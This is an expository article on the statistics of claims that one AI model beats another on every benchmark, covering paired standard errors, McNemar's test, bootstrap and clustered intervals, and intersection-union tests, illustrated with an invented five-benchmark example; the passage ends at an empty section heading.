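# Statistical tests for the claim that one AI model beats another on every benchmark

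## What it means to say that one model beats another on every benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which developers of large language models use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to repair or charts to read. A company that releases a new model usually publishes a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, and often says that the new model leads on every benchmark, or nearly every one. Each score is only an estimate of how well a model does on tasks of that kind, so a model that scores higher on a few hundred tasks may not be better at such tasks in general. A claim that a model is better on all ten benchmarks in a table is false if it is wrong about even one of them.

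Claims of this sort were common in 2026. In June Anthropic called its new Claude Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability". In July it released Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which reports the company's own tests, described Opus 5 as "substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 across the board". The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, put Astra ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of the more than thirty capability rows where both have a score. These leads vary widely in size. The Next Web (2026) reported a rise from 7.8% to 99.9% on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, while on LifeSciBench Astra scored 60.3% and Sol 59.9%.

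For example, Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of 14 benchmarks without error bars. Ten of them have scores for both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 is ahead on all ten, by margins from 2.4 percentage points on the chart-reading test Chartography to 35.1 points on a robotics simulation.

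Whether Fable 5.2 wins on every benchmark depends on the rival. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Against Claude Opus 5.5, the answer depends on how one benchmark, a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, is scored. Fable 5.2 leads by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark the work against a checklist, but trails by 1785 to 1800 on an Elo rating, which comes from comparing the models' outputs in pairs. So a claim to win "on every benchmark" needs a named rival, a fixed list of benchmarks and a fixed way of scoring each. It also needs comparable conditions, and Anthropic notes some exceptions under its table. For example, on one cybersecurity benchmark, each company's scores come from a different set of tasks.

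### Reported scores and true scores

A benchmark consists of separately scored *items*, such as questions or bugs. A *run* is one attempt at an item. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs at the same item can end differently. The *reported score* is the average over the tester's items and runs. The numbers of items and runs vary a lot. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a suite of nine benchmarks with 40 to 3,000 questions each. The firm runs each question one to five times.

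People who compare models want to know each model's *true score*, the score it would get over unlimited items of the same kind and unlimited runs. Nobody observes this score. Someone who cared only about the 66 particular tasks in a benchmark could define it as the score over unlimited runs of those tasks, but hardly anyone who says that a model is better at coding means that. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing models, describes an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate, and complains that the usual practice is to take two such estimates and "declare the higher one better".

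The *standard error* measures the noise in a reported score. It is the standard deviation of the scores the tester would get by repeating the whole evaluation many times, with new items and new runs each time. A reported score lies within about two standard errors of the true score roughly 95% of the time.

Developers sometimes publish standard errors. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models' scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research. The testers ran every task at least ten times, but the errors stayed that large because, on two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Repeating such tasks adds little information, so reducing the errors would require more tasks.

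For Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, the same card lists a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The testers made 660 to 990 attempts per model, or ten to fifteen per task, and the standard error is almost exactly what that many independent attempts would produce. But attempts at the same task are not independent, so the figure probably understates how far a measured score typically falls from the true score as defined here.

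A model measured twice gives a feel for the size of the problem. Anthropic scored Claude Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the public leaderboard had it at 44.5%. On Terminal-Bench-Science the order reversed, with 24.7% from Anthropic and 21.4% from the leaderboard. Anthropic puts both gaps down to noise, reasonably enough. Yet gaps of 2.5 and 3.3 points between a model and itself are larger than the 2.4 points by which Fable 5.2 leads Astra on Chartography. (The benchmarks differ, and Chartography may well be less noisy. The release table gives no way to tell.)

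A reported score can differ from the true score for reasons other than noise, and a standard error does not account for them. OpenAI notes that its Astra tables show the highest score achieved, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above the true score. Anthropic took its rivals' figures in the Fable 5.1 card from the rivals' own publications or from leaderboards, so two numbers in one row may come from different test set-ups.

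Even large benchmarks leave the order of some models uncertain. Chandrahas ranked nine models by their published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions, and tested the eight gaps between adjacent models. Three of the gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons among nine models. He had only the overall scores, not the answers to each question, so he had to use a less sensitive test. Three is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of gaps that are not significant.

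### An example suite

Release tables rarely include the item-by-item results needed for a proper test, so the example here is invented. Models A and B each attempt every item on five benchmarks once, and every answer is either right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Items | A correct | B correct | Right only by A | Right only by B | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 390 | 360 | 70 | 40 | 6.0 |
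| Science | 198 | 186 | 180 | 12 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics | 1,000 | 800 | 750 | 110 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Agent tasks | 100 | 55 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 2,000 | 1,920 | 1,910 | 50 | 40 | 0.5 |

A leads on all five benchmarks. The size of each lead depends only on the columns for items that exactly one model gets right. On the coding benchmark, both models solve 320 items and both fail 70, so those 390 items contribute nothing to the difference. Of the other 110, A solves 70 and B solves 40, which gives A a lead of (70 − 40)/500, or 6 points. A difference computed item by item in this way is a *paired difference*, and the share of items that exactly one model gets right, here 110/500 or 22%, is the *discordance rate*.

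The agent tasks are the easiest place to see what a statistical test does. A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the statement that the tester hopes to reject. Here it is that A is truly no better than B at agent tasks. The version of that statement which is hardest to reject is that the two are exactly equal. If they are, then each of the 23 tasks on which they split was as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a fair coin. A won 13 of the 23. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as favourable to A as the one observed. The chance of 13 or more heads in 23 tosses is 0.34, so equal models would produce a lead of this size or larger about a third of the time. (It does not follow that the probability of A being no better is 34%. The p-value takes the null hypothesis for granted and so cannot be the probability that it is true.)

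The *false-positive rate* of a test is the probability that it leads to a claim of superiority when the null hypothesis is true. By convention, testers keep it at or below 5% by claiming superiority only when the p-value is 0.05 or less. With 23 split tasks, A would have to win at least 16 to meet that threshold.

*Power* is the probability that a test establishes a true claim. Suppose A really is better at agent tasks by as much as the sample suggests, so that it wins a split task with probability 13/23. It would then reach 16 wins out of 23 only about 15% of the time. A benchmark of this size would usually fail to establish a real three-point lead, so such a failure is poor evidence that the models are equal.

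### Four meanings of "beats on all"

The true difference on benchmark $k$, $\delta_k$, is model A's true score minus model B's. The reported difference is $d_k = \delta_k + e_k$, where $e_k$ is the error from using a limited number of items and runs. With $K$ benchmarks, "A beats B on all of them" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sweep | $\delta_k + e_k > 0$ for every $k$ |
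| Strict dominance | $\delta_k > 0$ for every $k$ |
| Dominance within margins | $\delta_k \ge -m_k$ for every $k$, and $\delta_j > 0$ for at least one $j$ |
| Higher average | $w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_K\delta_K > 0$ |

In the condition for dominance within margins, the margin $m_k$ is the largest difference on benchmark $k$ that the tester, before seeing the data, declares too small to matter. In the condition for a higher average, the weights $w_k$ are positive and add up to 1.

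Of the four claims, a sweep is the only one about the scores in a table, errors included, so it is the only one a reader can check by looking. The other three are about the models. Readers who take "across the board" literally presumably take it to mean strict dominance, but a release table shows only a sweep, or something close to one.

Some of the three claims about the models can be true while others are false. Suppose the true differences between A and B on the example suite are 6, 3, 5, 3 and −0.5 points in A's favor, with a margin of one point on every benchmark. Strict dominance is false because B is better on the knowledge benchmark. Dominance within margins holds because half a point is inside the margin, and A's simple average is 3.3 points higher. If the last difference is −6 instead, dominance within margins also fails, but A's average is still 2.2 points higher.

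A model can also satisfy dominance within margins and have a lower average, because the small permitted losses add up. With margins of one point, this happens when a model is half a point better on one benchmark and 0.9 points worse on the other four.

A model's average score depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Artificial Analysis gives Terminal-Bench-Science 15% of its Intelligence Index and its version of AutomationBench 5%, and another firm could defensibly do the reverse. Strict dominance, which means being better on every benchmark, doesn't depend on the weights. If model A is truly better than model B on every benchmark, A has the higher average under every set of weights. The converse also holds, because if A were worse on even one benchmark, putting nearly all the weight on that benchmark would give B the higher average.

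OpenAI's own tables show that a model can win most individual benchmarks and still have a lower average on an index. Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on every individual benchmark where both have scores except Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. But on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7. These results are consistent because the index is a weighted average of a different set of benchmarks.

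Safety arguments also use such comparisons, and their conclusions can depend on which meaning is intended. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic supports its risk assessment partly with the statement that Opus 5 "is not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. "Overall" seems to refer to an average, but a model that is weaker on average can still be stronger at a dangerous task.

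### How much a sweep proves

A sweep can serve as a test of strict dominance only if a model that was not better would probably have lost on at least one benchmark. Whether it would have depends on what "not better" means.

Start with two models that are exactly equal on five benchmarks, and ignore exact ties in the reported scores. On each benchmark A comes out ahead with probability 1/2. If the errors on the five benchmarks are independent, A sweeps with probability

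$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3.1\%.$$

That is below the conventional 5%, so a sweep of five looks like respectable evidence.

That figure assumes that the five errors are independent. Errors from separate items and separate runs should be close to independent, but a common cause can push all five results the same way. Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench as very sensitive to time limits and computing resources, and a time limit that is too short for one model may lower its scores on every agentic benchmark at once. If the five errors are perfectly correlated, the five comparisons amount to a single coin toss, and A wins all five half the time.

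For an intermediate case, let each error be $e_k = u_k - u_0$, where $u_0$ is a disturbance common to all five benchmarks, each of $u_1$ to $u_5$ affects only one benchmark, and all six are independent draws from the same distribution. Any two errors then have a correlation of one half. A sweeps exactly when $u_0$ is the smallest of the six draws, which by symmetry has probability 1/6, or about 17%.

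The 1/32 also assumes that someone chose both A and the five benchmarks before seeing the results. The chance that either model wins on all five is 1/16. Choosing the benchmarks afterwards raises the chance far more. If two equal models are tested on ten independent benchmarks, A leads on at least five of them 62% of the time, and a developer could then report only five of those and show A winning on every one.

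Still, if the benchmarks were fixed beforehand, a long sweep is strong evidence that the two models are not equal. If Fable 5.2 and Astra were equal and the errors were independent, a model specified in advance would win all ten rows of their comparison once in 1,024 times. But hardly anybody suspects that those two models are equal on everything. A more reasonable doubt is that a claim to win on every benchmark may be false for at least one of them.

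Suppose A is better than B by twenty points on each of four benchmarks and exactly equal to it on the fifth. Strict dominance is false, because $\delta_5 = 0$. A is almost certain to score higher on the first four and has a 50% chance of scoring higher on the fifth, so it sweeps all five half the time. Treating every sweep as proof of strict dominance would therefore give a false-positive rate of 50% in this case, ten times the conventional 5% limit.

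Adding a sixth and a seventh benchmark on which A is far ahead leaves A's chance of a sweep at 50%. Adding items to the fifth benchmark doesn't change that chance either, because two equal models are equally likely to come out ahead however many items they attempt. The problem doesn't require an exact tie. If B is truly better on the fifth benchmark by two points, and the reported difference there has a standard error of four points, A still sweeps about 31% of the time.

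The calculation for equal models gave a false-positive rate of only 3.1% because the models were tied on all five benchmarks, so A had to come out ahead by chance on every one. If A is far ahead on some benchmarks and tied on the rest, the rate is 6.25% with four ties, 25% with two, and 50% with one. The rate is therefore highest when A is stronger on nearly every benchmark, which is also when a developer is likely to announce a clean win. A valid test of strict dominance must keep false positives to 5% even then, and the standard way to do so is a joint test that requires a statistically significant lead on each benchmark separately.

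A model that is truly better on every benchmark can also lose on some of them in the reported results. Suppose A is better on all five benchmarks, each time by exactly one standard error of the reported difference, and the errors are independent. A then scores higher on any one benchmark with probability 0.84 and on all five with probability $0.84^5$, or about 42%, so the table would show at least one loss for A about 58% of the time.

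## Error bars for the difference on one benchmark

A test of strict dominance starts with the uncertainty of the lead on a single benchmark. On the example suite's coding benchmark, A leads B by 6 points. The test needs an error bar for that difference, but published tables usually give error bars for each model's score instead, if they give any. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

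Researchers who do report error bars usually start from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written at Anthropic. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited population, which is the idea behind the true score, and applies the ordinary statistics of experiments. To compare two models, Miller mainly recommends analyzing paired differences, the differences between their scores on each question, instead of the two totals.

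### The paired standard error

Let $D_i$ be 1 if only A gets item $i$ right, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of the $D_i$ is A's lead, $d$. The square of $D_i$ is 1 on every item that splits the models and 0 elsewhere, so the average of the squares is the discordance rate, $c$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, here $c - d^2$. Dividing by the number of items $n$ gives the variance of the lead, and the square root of that is its standard error:

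$$\mathrm{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{c - d^2}{n}}$$

For coding, $c$ is 0.22 and $d$ is 0.06, so the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.22 - 0.0036)/500}$, or 2.08 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the lead gives a one-sided 95% *lower bound*, which would fall below the true difference in about 95% of repeated evaluations. For coding, this bound is 2.6 points.

| Benchmark | A's lead | Paired standard error | Standard error ignoring pairing | Lower bound | McNemar p-value |
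|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.0 | 2.08 | 2.73 | 2.6 | 0.003 |
| Science | 3.0 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics | 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.86 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
| Agent tasks | 3.0 | 4.79 | 7.05 | −4.9 | 0.34 |
| Knowledge | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.64 | −0.3 | 0.17 |

A leads on all five benchmarks, but the lower bound on its lead is above zero only on coding and mathematics. The knowledge benchmark has the most items and the smallest standard error, but even 2,000 items are too few to distinguish A's half-point lead there from zero.

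The fourth column gives the standard error an analyst would get by treating the two scores as results from separate exams. The variances of the two scores then add, and the standard error for coding rises from 2.08 to 2.73 points. That is too large because the models tend to fail the same items. If their successes were unrelated, they would both solve about 56% of the coding items (0.78 × 0.72), but they both solve 64%. An unpaired comparison would need 1.7 times as many items to be as precise. The gain from pairing is often larger on real benchmarks. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Across the 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

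A reader who has only the two scores can bound the paired standard error but can't compute it. With scores of 78% for A and 72% for B, the discordance rate is at least 6% (if A solves everything that B solves) and at most 50% (if the models never fail on the same item), so the standard error is between 1.1 and 3.2 points. Even with the largest standard error, the lower bound on A's lead in coding is 0.8 points, so the item-by-item results aren't needed to show that this particular lead is above zero.

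The standard error of one model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of a difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the two are usually close with one run per item. For coding, this estimate is 1.9 points instead of 2.1.

### McNemar's test

The coin-toss calculation for the agent tasks in the previous section was an exact, one-sided *McNemar test*, a version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the split items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For larger counts, a normal approximation is nearly as accurate. On coding, A wins 70 of the split items and B wins 40, so the test statistic is $(70-40)/\sqrt{70+40}$, or 2.86. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives 2.88 instead, because McNemar's test assumes a true difference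 of zero, which removes the $d^2$ from the standard error formula.

Variants of the test can disagree in close cases. Kotawala gives the example of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, where a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 items has a two-sided p-value of 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. No important conclusion should depend on which test is used in such a case. The exact test is slightly too cautious because counts are whole numbers, so its false-positive rate usually cannot be exactly 5%. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items and a target power of 80%, the median power was 76% for the exact test and 79% for the approximate one. The *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, also reached 79%. On the agent tasks, it lowers the p-value from 0.34 to 0.27.

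When a benchmark awards partial credit, there is no simple count of wins. A *permutation test* can be used instead, which randomly flips the signs of the paired differences many times and counts how often the resulting lead is at least as large as the observed one. For right-or-wrong items, it amounts to the exact McNemar test. The evalci library by Chandrahas offers both tests, and switches from the approximate to the exact McNemar test when fewer than 25 items have one model right and the other wrong.

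McNemar's test can detect very small differences between similar models. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used the exact one-sided version to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. They ran several versions of Llama and Mistral models on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. As a control, they reran one Llama model unchanged, then with different software, on a single processor and on different hardware. None of this should affect the answers in theory, but rounding errors changed the score on 1.3 to 2.8% of the items. The changes went about equally in both directions, and the test found no significant loss of accuracy.

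By contrast, storing part of the same model's working memory in 8-bit numbers changed the score on 9.0% of items and reduced accuracy by 0.79 points (standard error 0.19, p ≈ 0.00002). Another 8-bit version changed the score on 8.7% of items, but its accuracy rose by 0.04 points, so a high discordance rate is not a sign that accuracy fell.

Kübler and colleagues also count a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model as significant, but the evidence for this drop is weaker. They flag a model if any of three tests, each combining the benchmarks differently, gives a p-value below 0.05. The smallest of the three p-values was 0.025, and a simple correction for using three tests would raise it to 0.075.

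### Related questions

The formula for the paired standard error assumes that items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, taking many bugs from one code repository, or translating one problem into ten languages. If a passage happens to suit model A, A is likely to do better on many of the questions about it, so treating those questions as independent overstates the evidence that A reads better.

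The remedy that Miller borrowed from the social sciences is the *clustered standard error*. For each group $g$ of related items, the analyst adds up the deviations of the paired differences from the overall lead, squares the total, and then sums over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} (D_i - d)\Big)^2}$$

If the items in a group are unrelated, their deviations largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the deviations all have the same sign, the squared total is large. With $m$ items in every group and a correlation of $\rho$ between the paired differences of any two items in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$, called the *design effect*. Suppose the 500 coding items came from 100 repositories, five from each, with a correlation of 0.2. The design effect would be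 1.8, the standard error would rise from 2.08 to 2.79 points, and the lower bound would fall from 2.6 to 1.4.

The adjustment can be much larger for a single model's score. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary error was 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.1 times as large.

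Taking differences removes some of this correlation, since a hard passage is hard for both models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala found a median correlation within subjects of only 0.001 across the nine gaps between neighbours in a top ten. But with about 859 questions per subject, even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, 6.6 points apart, a correlation of 0.036 multiplied the variance by 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to detect such a gap 80% of the time from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. With this adjustment, the benchmark was too small to detect six of the nine gaps that reliably, up from four.

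It is debatable whether subjects should count as groups in that sense. Clustering by subject makes sense if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range that the benchmark could have covered. If the claim is only about these 14, in these proportions, the differences between them are part of what the benchmark measures, not noise. The choice matters a good deal, because the number of gaps too small for the benchmark to resolve ranged from five to nine under Kotawala's other groupings. Qiu (2026) gives a similar warning in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, based on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no shared sources. Grouping the problems by subject and difficulty seemed to show strong clustering, but this disappeared when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

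When items share a source, the number of sources can matter more than the number of items. Qiu showed this with GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates by changing names and numbers. One small model's score on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.65 points across samples. The standard deviation rose to 9.24 points when the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates, and nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the model's score on the whole pool only 51% of the time.

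### Noise from items and noise from runs

Running every item several times also makes a comparison more precise, though only up to a point. With $K$ runs per item for each model, Miller's formula for the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's result on a given item varies from run to run, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two models' chances of success varies from item to item. More runs per item reduce the run-to-run noise, but only more items reduce the item-to-item noise. In an example with 198 items, Miller sets $\omega^2$ at 1/9 and the run variances at 1/6 each. The standard error is then 4.7 percentage points with one run per item, 2.7 with ten, and 2.4 with unlimited runs.

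Wang measured the two components, calling them *prediction noise* (from runs) and *data noise* (from items), and found that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error due to items was typically less than half the standard error due to runs. Pairing cancels most of the variation in task difficulty, leaving mostly prediction noise. Extra runs added little in Anthropic's experience with Terminal-Bench-Science because the errors there were for single scores, which include all of that variation.

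Combining pairing with repeated runs can greatly reduce the gap needed for significance. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison with one run per problem needs a gap of 11 percentage points for significance at the two-sided 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

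A second example follows two training runs that started from the same model, tested on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The paired lead of one over the other was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per bug, and 3.5 after averaging each bug's results over five consecutive saved versions of the model. (Strictly speaking, the second figure compares two stretches of training and not two models.)

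Wang's finding did not hold on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code does, when the models ran at a low temperature, a setting that makes their output less random. Item noise was the larger component there. All of the data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not adjust for related questions.

Averaging over enough runs can also make a trivial difference significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. Enough runs will establish that the second is better. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

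Some published error bars include only run noise. The simplest way to produce one is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the scores. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for doing this, because such an error bar measures how much the score would vary if the same tasks were rerun, but not how much it would change with other tasks of the same kind.

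### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* uses simulation instead of formulas. It treats the benchmark's items as a stand-in for the whole population of items and draws new benchmarks from them. For the lead on coding, it works as follows.

1. List the 500 items, each with both models' results.
2. Draw 500 items from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
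3. Compute A's lead on the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 some 10,000 times.
5. Take the 5th percentile of the 10,000 leads as the lower bound.

Each item drawn in the bootstrap must include both models' results. Drawing A's items and B's items separately loses the pairing and gives a standard error of 2.73 points again. The paired bootstrap gives 2.08 points, the same as the formula apart from simulation error. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages and useful mainly for complicated statistics or sampling schemes.

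What an interval says about the world depends on what the analyst redraws.

| Unit redrawn | What the interval generalises to |
|---|---|
| Runs within each item, with the items fixed | New runs on the same items |
| Items, each with all its runs | New items of the same kind, and new runs |
| Groups of related items, kept whole | New passages, repositories or templates, with new items and runs |
| Benchmarks | New benchmarks similar to those in the suite |

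Redrawing at every level at once (first groups, then items within each group, then runs within each item) overstates the noise in a simple average. The results of a drawn group already contain the noise from its particular items and runs, so redrawing those adds the same noise a second time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a two-stage scheme of this kind, drawing from 53 groups and then from the cases within each. It also notes that the same cases recur across groups, so a full treatment would have to redraw the shared cases as well.

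Resampling whole groups widens intervals by an amount that depends on the data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks models by 1,200 pairwise comparisons of research proposals, six from each of 200 sets. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals of four models by 11 to 27%, but all 10,000 resamples still gave the same ranking.

Redrawing benchmarks is rarely worth doing. The example suite has only five, and nobody picked them at random from a population of benchmarks. A's reported lead is positive on all five, so its average lead is positive in every possible redraw, even if A would trail on a sixth benchmark. A claim of strict dominance doesn't need this step because it concerns only the benchmarks in the suite.

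Reading the bounds off the percentiles, as in step 5, gives a *percentile interval*. This interval can be inaccurate when the statistic is biased or its distribution is skewed. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) interval corrects for this by using different percentiles. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) explains that one correction comes from the share of bootstrap results below the original estimate, and the other from recomputing the estimate with one item left out at a time. For a lead measured on several hundred items, the two intervals hardly differ.

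### Small benchmarks

If a model answers all 30 questions on a short test correctly, every bootstrap sample also contains 30 correct answers, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The BCa correction can't widen it because the simulated scores don't vary, and the usual formula also gives a standard error of zero. Yet a model with a true score of 95% would get a perfect result on such a test more than a fifth of the time. The *exact* lower bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the true score at which a model would have a 5% chance of answering all 30 questions correctly, which is $0.05^{1/30}$, or 90.5%.

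The normal approximation fails in another way just short of a perfect score, where the interval can extend above 100%. For 19 correct answers out of 20, the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%. The *Wilson interval*, which uses the standard error calculated at each candidate true score, runs from 76% to 99%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores and 3 to 100 questions each, and counted how often various intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, and both did worse on smaller samples. Neither clustered nor paired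 standard errors solved the problem when there were few questions.

For single scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which combine the data with a starting assumption about how likely each true score is. Bayesian intervals performed best overall, but the test favored them because the simulated true scores came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed. When the two match, Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average by construction. In further simulations with other distributions, they generally did no worse than intervals based on a normal approximation.

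For paired right-or-wrong results, Arawjo's later simulations, with 15 to 100 items, support a simpler method by Bonett and Price, which was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. It adds one imaginary item that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, and then applies the usual formula. On the agent tasks, this only moves the lower bound from −4.9 to −5.1 points. The change matters much more if both models get 30 out of 30, because the ordinary paired standard error is then zero, as if the tie were certain. The Bonett–Price bounds are 7.3 points either side of zero.

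Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. None of the versions tested on paired right-or-wrong data reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap for graded scores and found its false-positive rate within a percentage point of 5%, but those simulations had 500 items, so the two results are compatible. By these standards, the bootstrap is safe for the coding, mathematics and knowledge benchmarks in the example suite and doubtful for the agent tasks.

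When items are related, the number of groups has to be large. Qiu drew sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks from a few repositories at a time and built intervals with the textbook method of redrawing whole repositories. With tasks from eight repositories, the intervals contained a system's score on all 500 tasks 91% of the time. Coverage fell to 53% with two repositories and to zero with one, since redrawing a single repository always returns the same tasks. Qiu also estimated the correlation within repositories from ten systems already run on the full benchmark and widened the ordinary intervals to match, which brought coverage to 94–95%. The same approach fell short on GSM-Symbolic when the score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, so it needs checking for each new kind of score.

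### Overlapping error bars

Overlapping error bars don't mean that two models are tied, though people often read them that way. On the coding benchmark, A's score of 78% has a two-sided 95% interval from 74.4 to 81.6%, and B's score of 72% has one from 68.1 to 75.9%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 1.9 to 10.1 points, which excludes zero.

Checking whether the error bars overlap is too strict a test, for two reasons. First, if both scores have the same standard error, $s$, the bars stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92$s$, the sum of their half-widths. But two independent scores rarely both have errors that large in the directions that widen the gap, so a gap of 2.77$s$ is enough for significance. Second, pairing lowers the threshold further, to about 2.1$s$ on coding, where A's and B's results have a correlation of 0.42.

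Kübler and colleagues tested an 8-bit Llama model whose accuracy was 41.65%, against 42.43% for the original. Each score has an error bar of about ±0.6 points, so the bars overlap substantially, but the paired test leaves almost no doubt that the 8-bit model is less accurate.

If two correctly computed 95% intervals do not overlap, however, the difference is significant at the 5% level, because the standard error of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two individual standard errors.

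An interval for the difference that includes zero does not establish a tie. On the agent tasks, the interval for A's lead runs from −4.9 to 10.9 points, so B could be nearly five points better, or A more than ten. We could call the models equal only if the whole interval fell within a margin set in advance.

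## Testing superiority on every benchmark at once

The tests so far deal with one benchmark at a time. To say that A is better on every benchmark in the example suite, a researcher needs a single verdict on all five, which most rankings don't require. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, observes that researchers usually call one model superior because its average score is higher, and argues that they should look at the difference on each dataset. A claim of strict dominance requires them to do so, because it is about each difference separately.

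The null hypothesis is that A is no better than B on at least one benchmark:

$$H_0:\ \delta_k \le 0 \text{ for at least one } k \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \delta_k > 0 \text{ for every } k$$

Under this null hypothesis, model A could be worse on all five benchmarks, far better on four and tied on the fifth, or anything in between. A valid test has to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% in each of these cases.

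In the standard test, the tester runs an ordinary one-sided test on each benchmark at the 5% level and claims strict dominance only if A passes every one. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*, a name that *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means* (Berger, 1988) traces to a 1973 paper by Gleser. The null hypothesis is the union of five smaller ones ("A is no better at coding", "A is no better at science" and so on), and the set of results that reject it is the intersection of the sets that reject each of the five.

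This rule is equivalent to requiring that all five lower bounds be above zero, or that the largest of the five p-values be at most 0.05. The largest p-value therefore serves as the p-value of the joint claim. On the example suite, that is the 0.34 from the agent tasks (0.27 with the approximate version of McNemar's test), so the claim of strict dominance fails even though A scores higher on all five benchmarks. It would fail without the agent tasks too, because knowledge and science, with p-values of 0.17 and 0.12, also have too little data to establish A's lead.

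### Why 5% on each benchmark is enough

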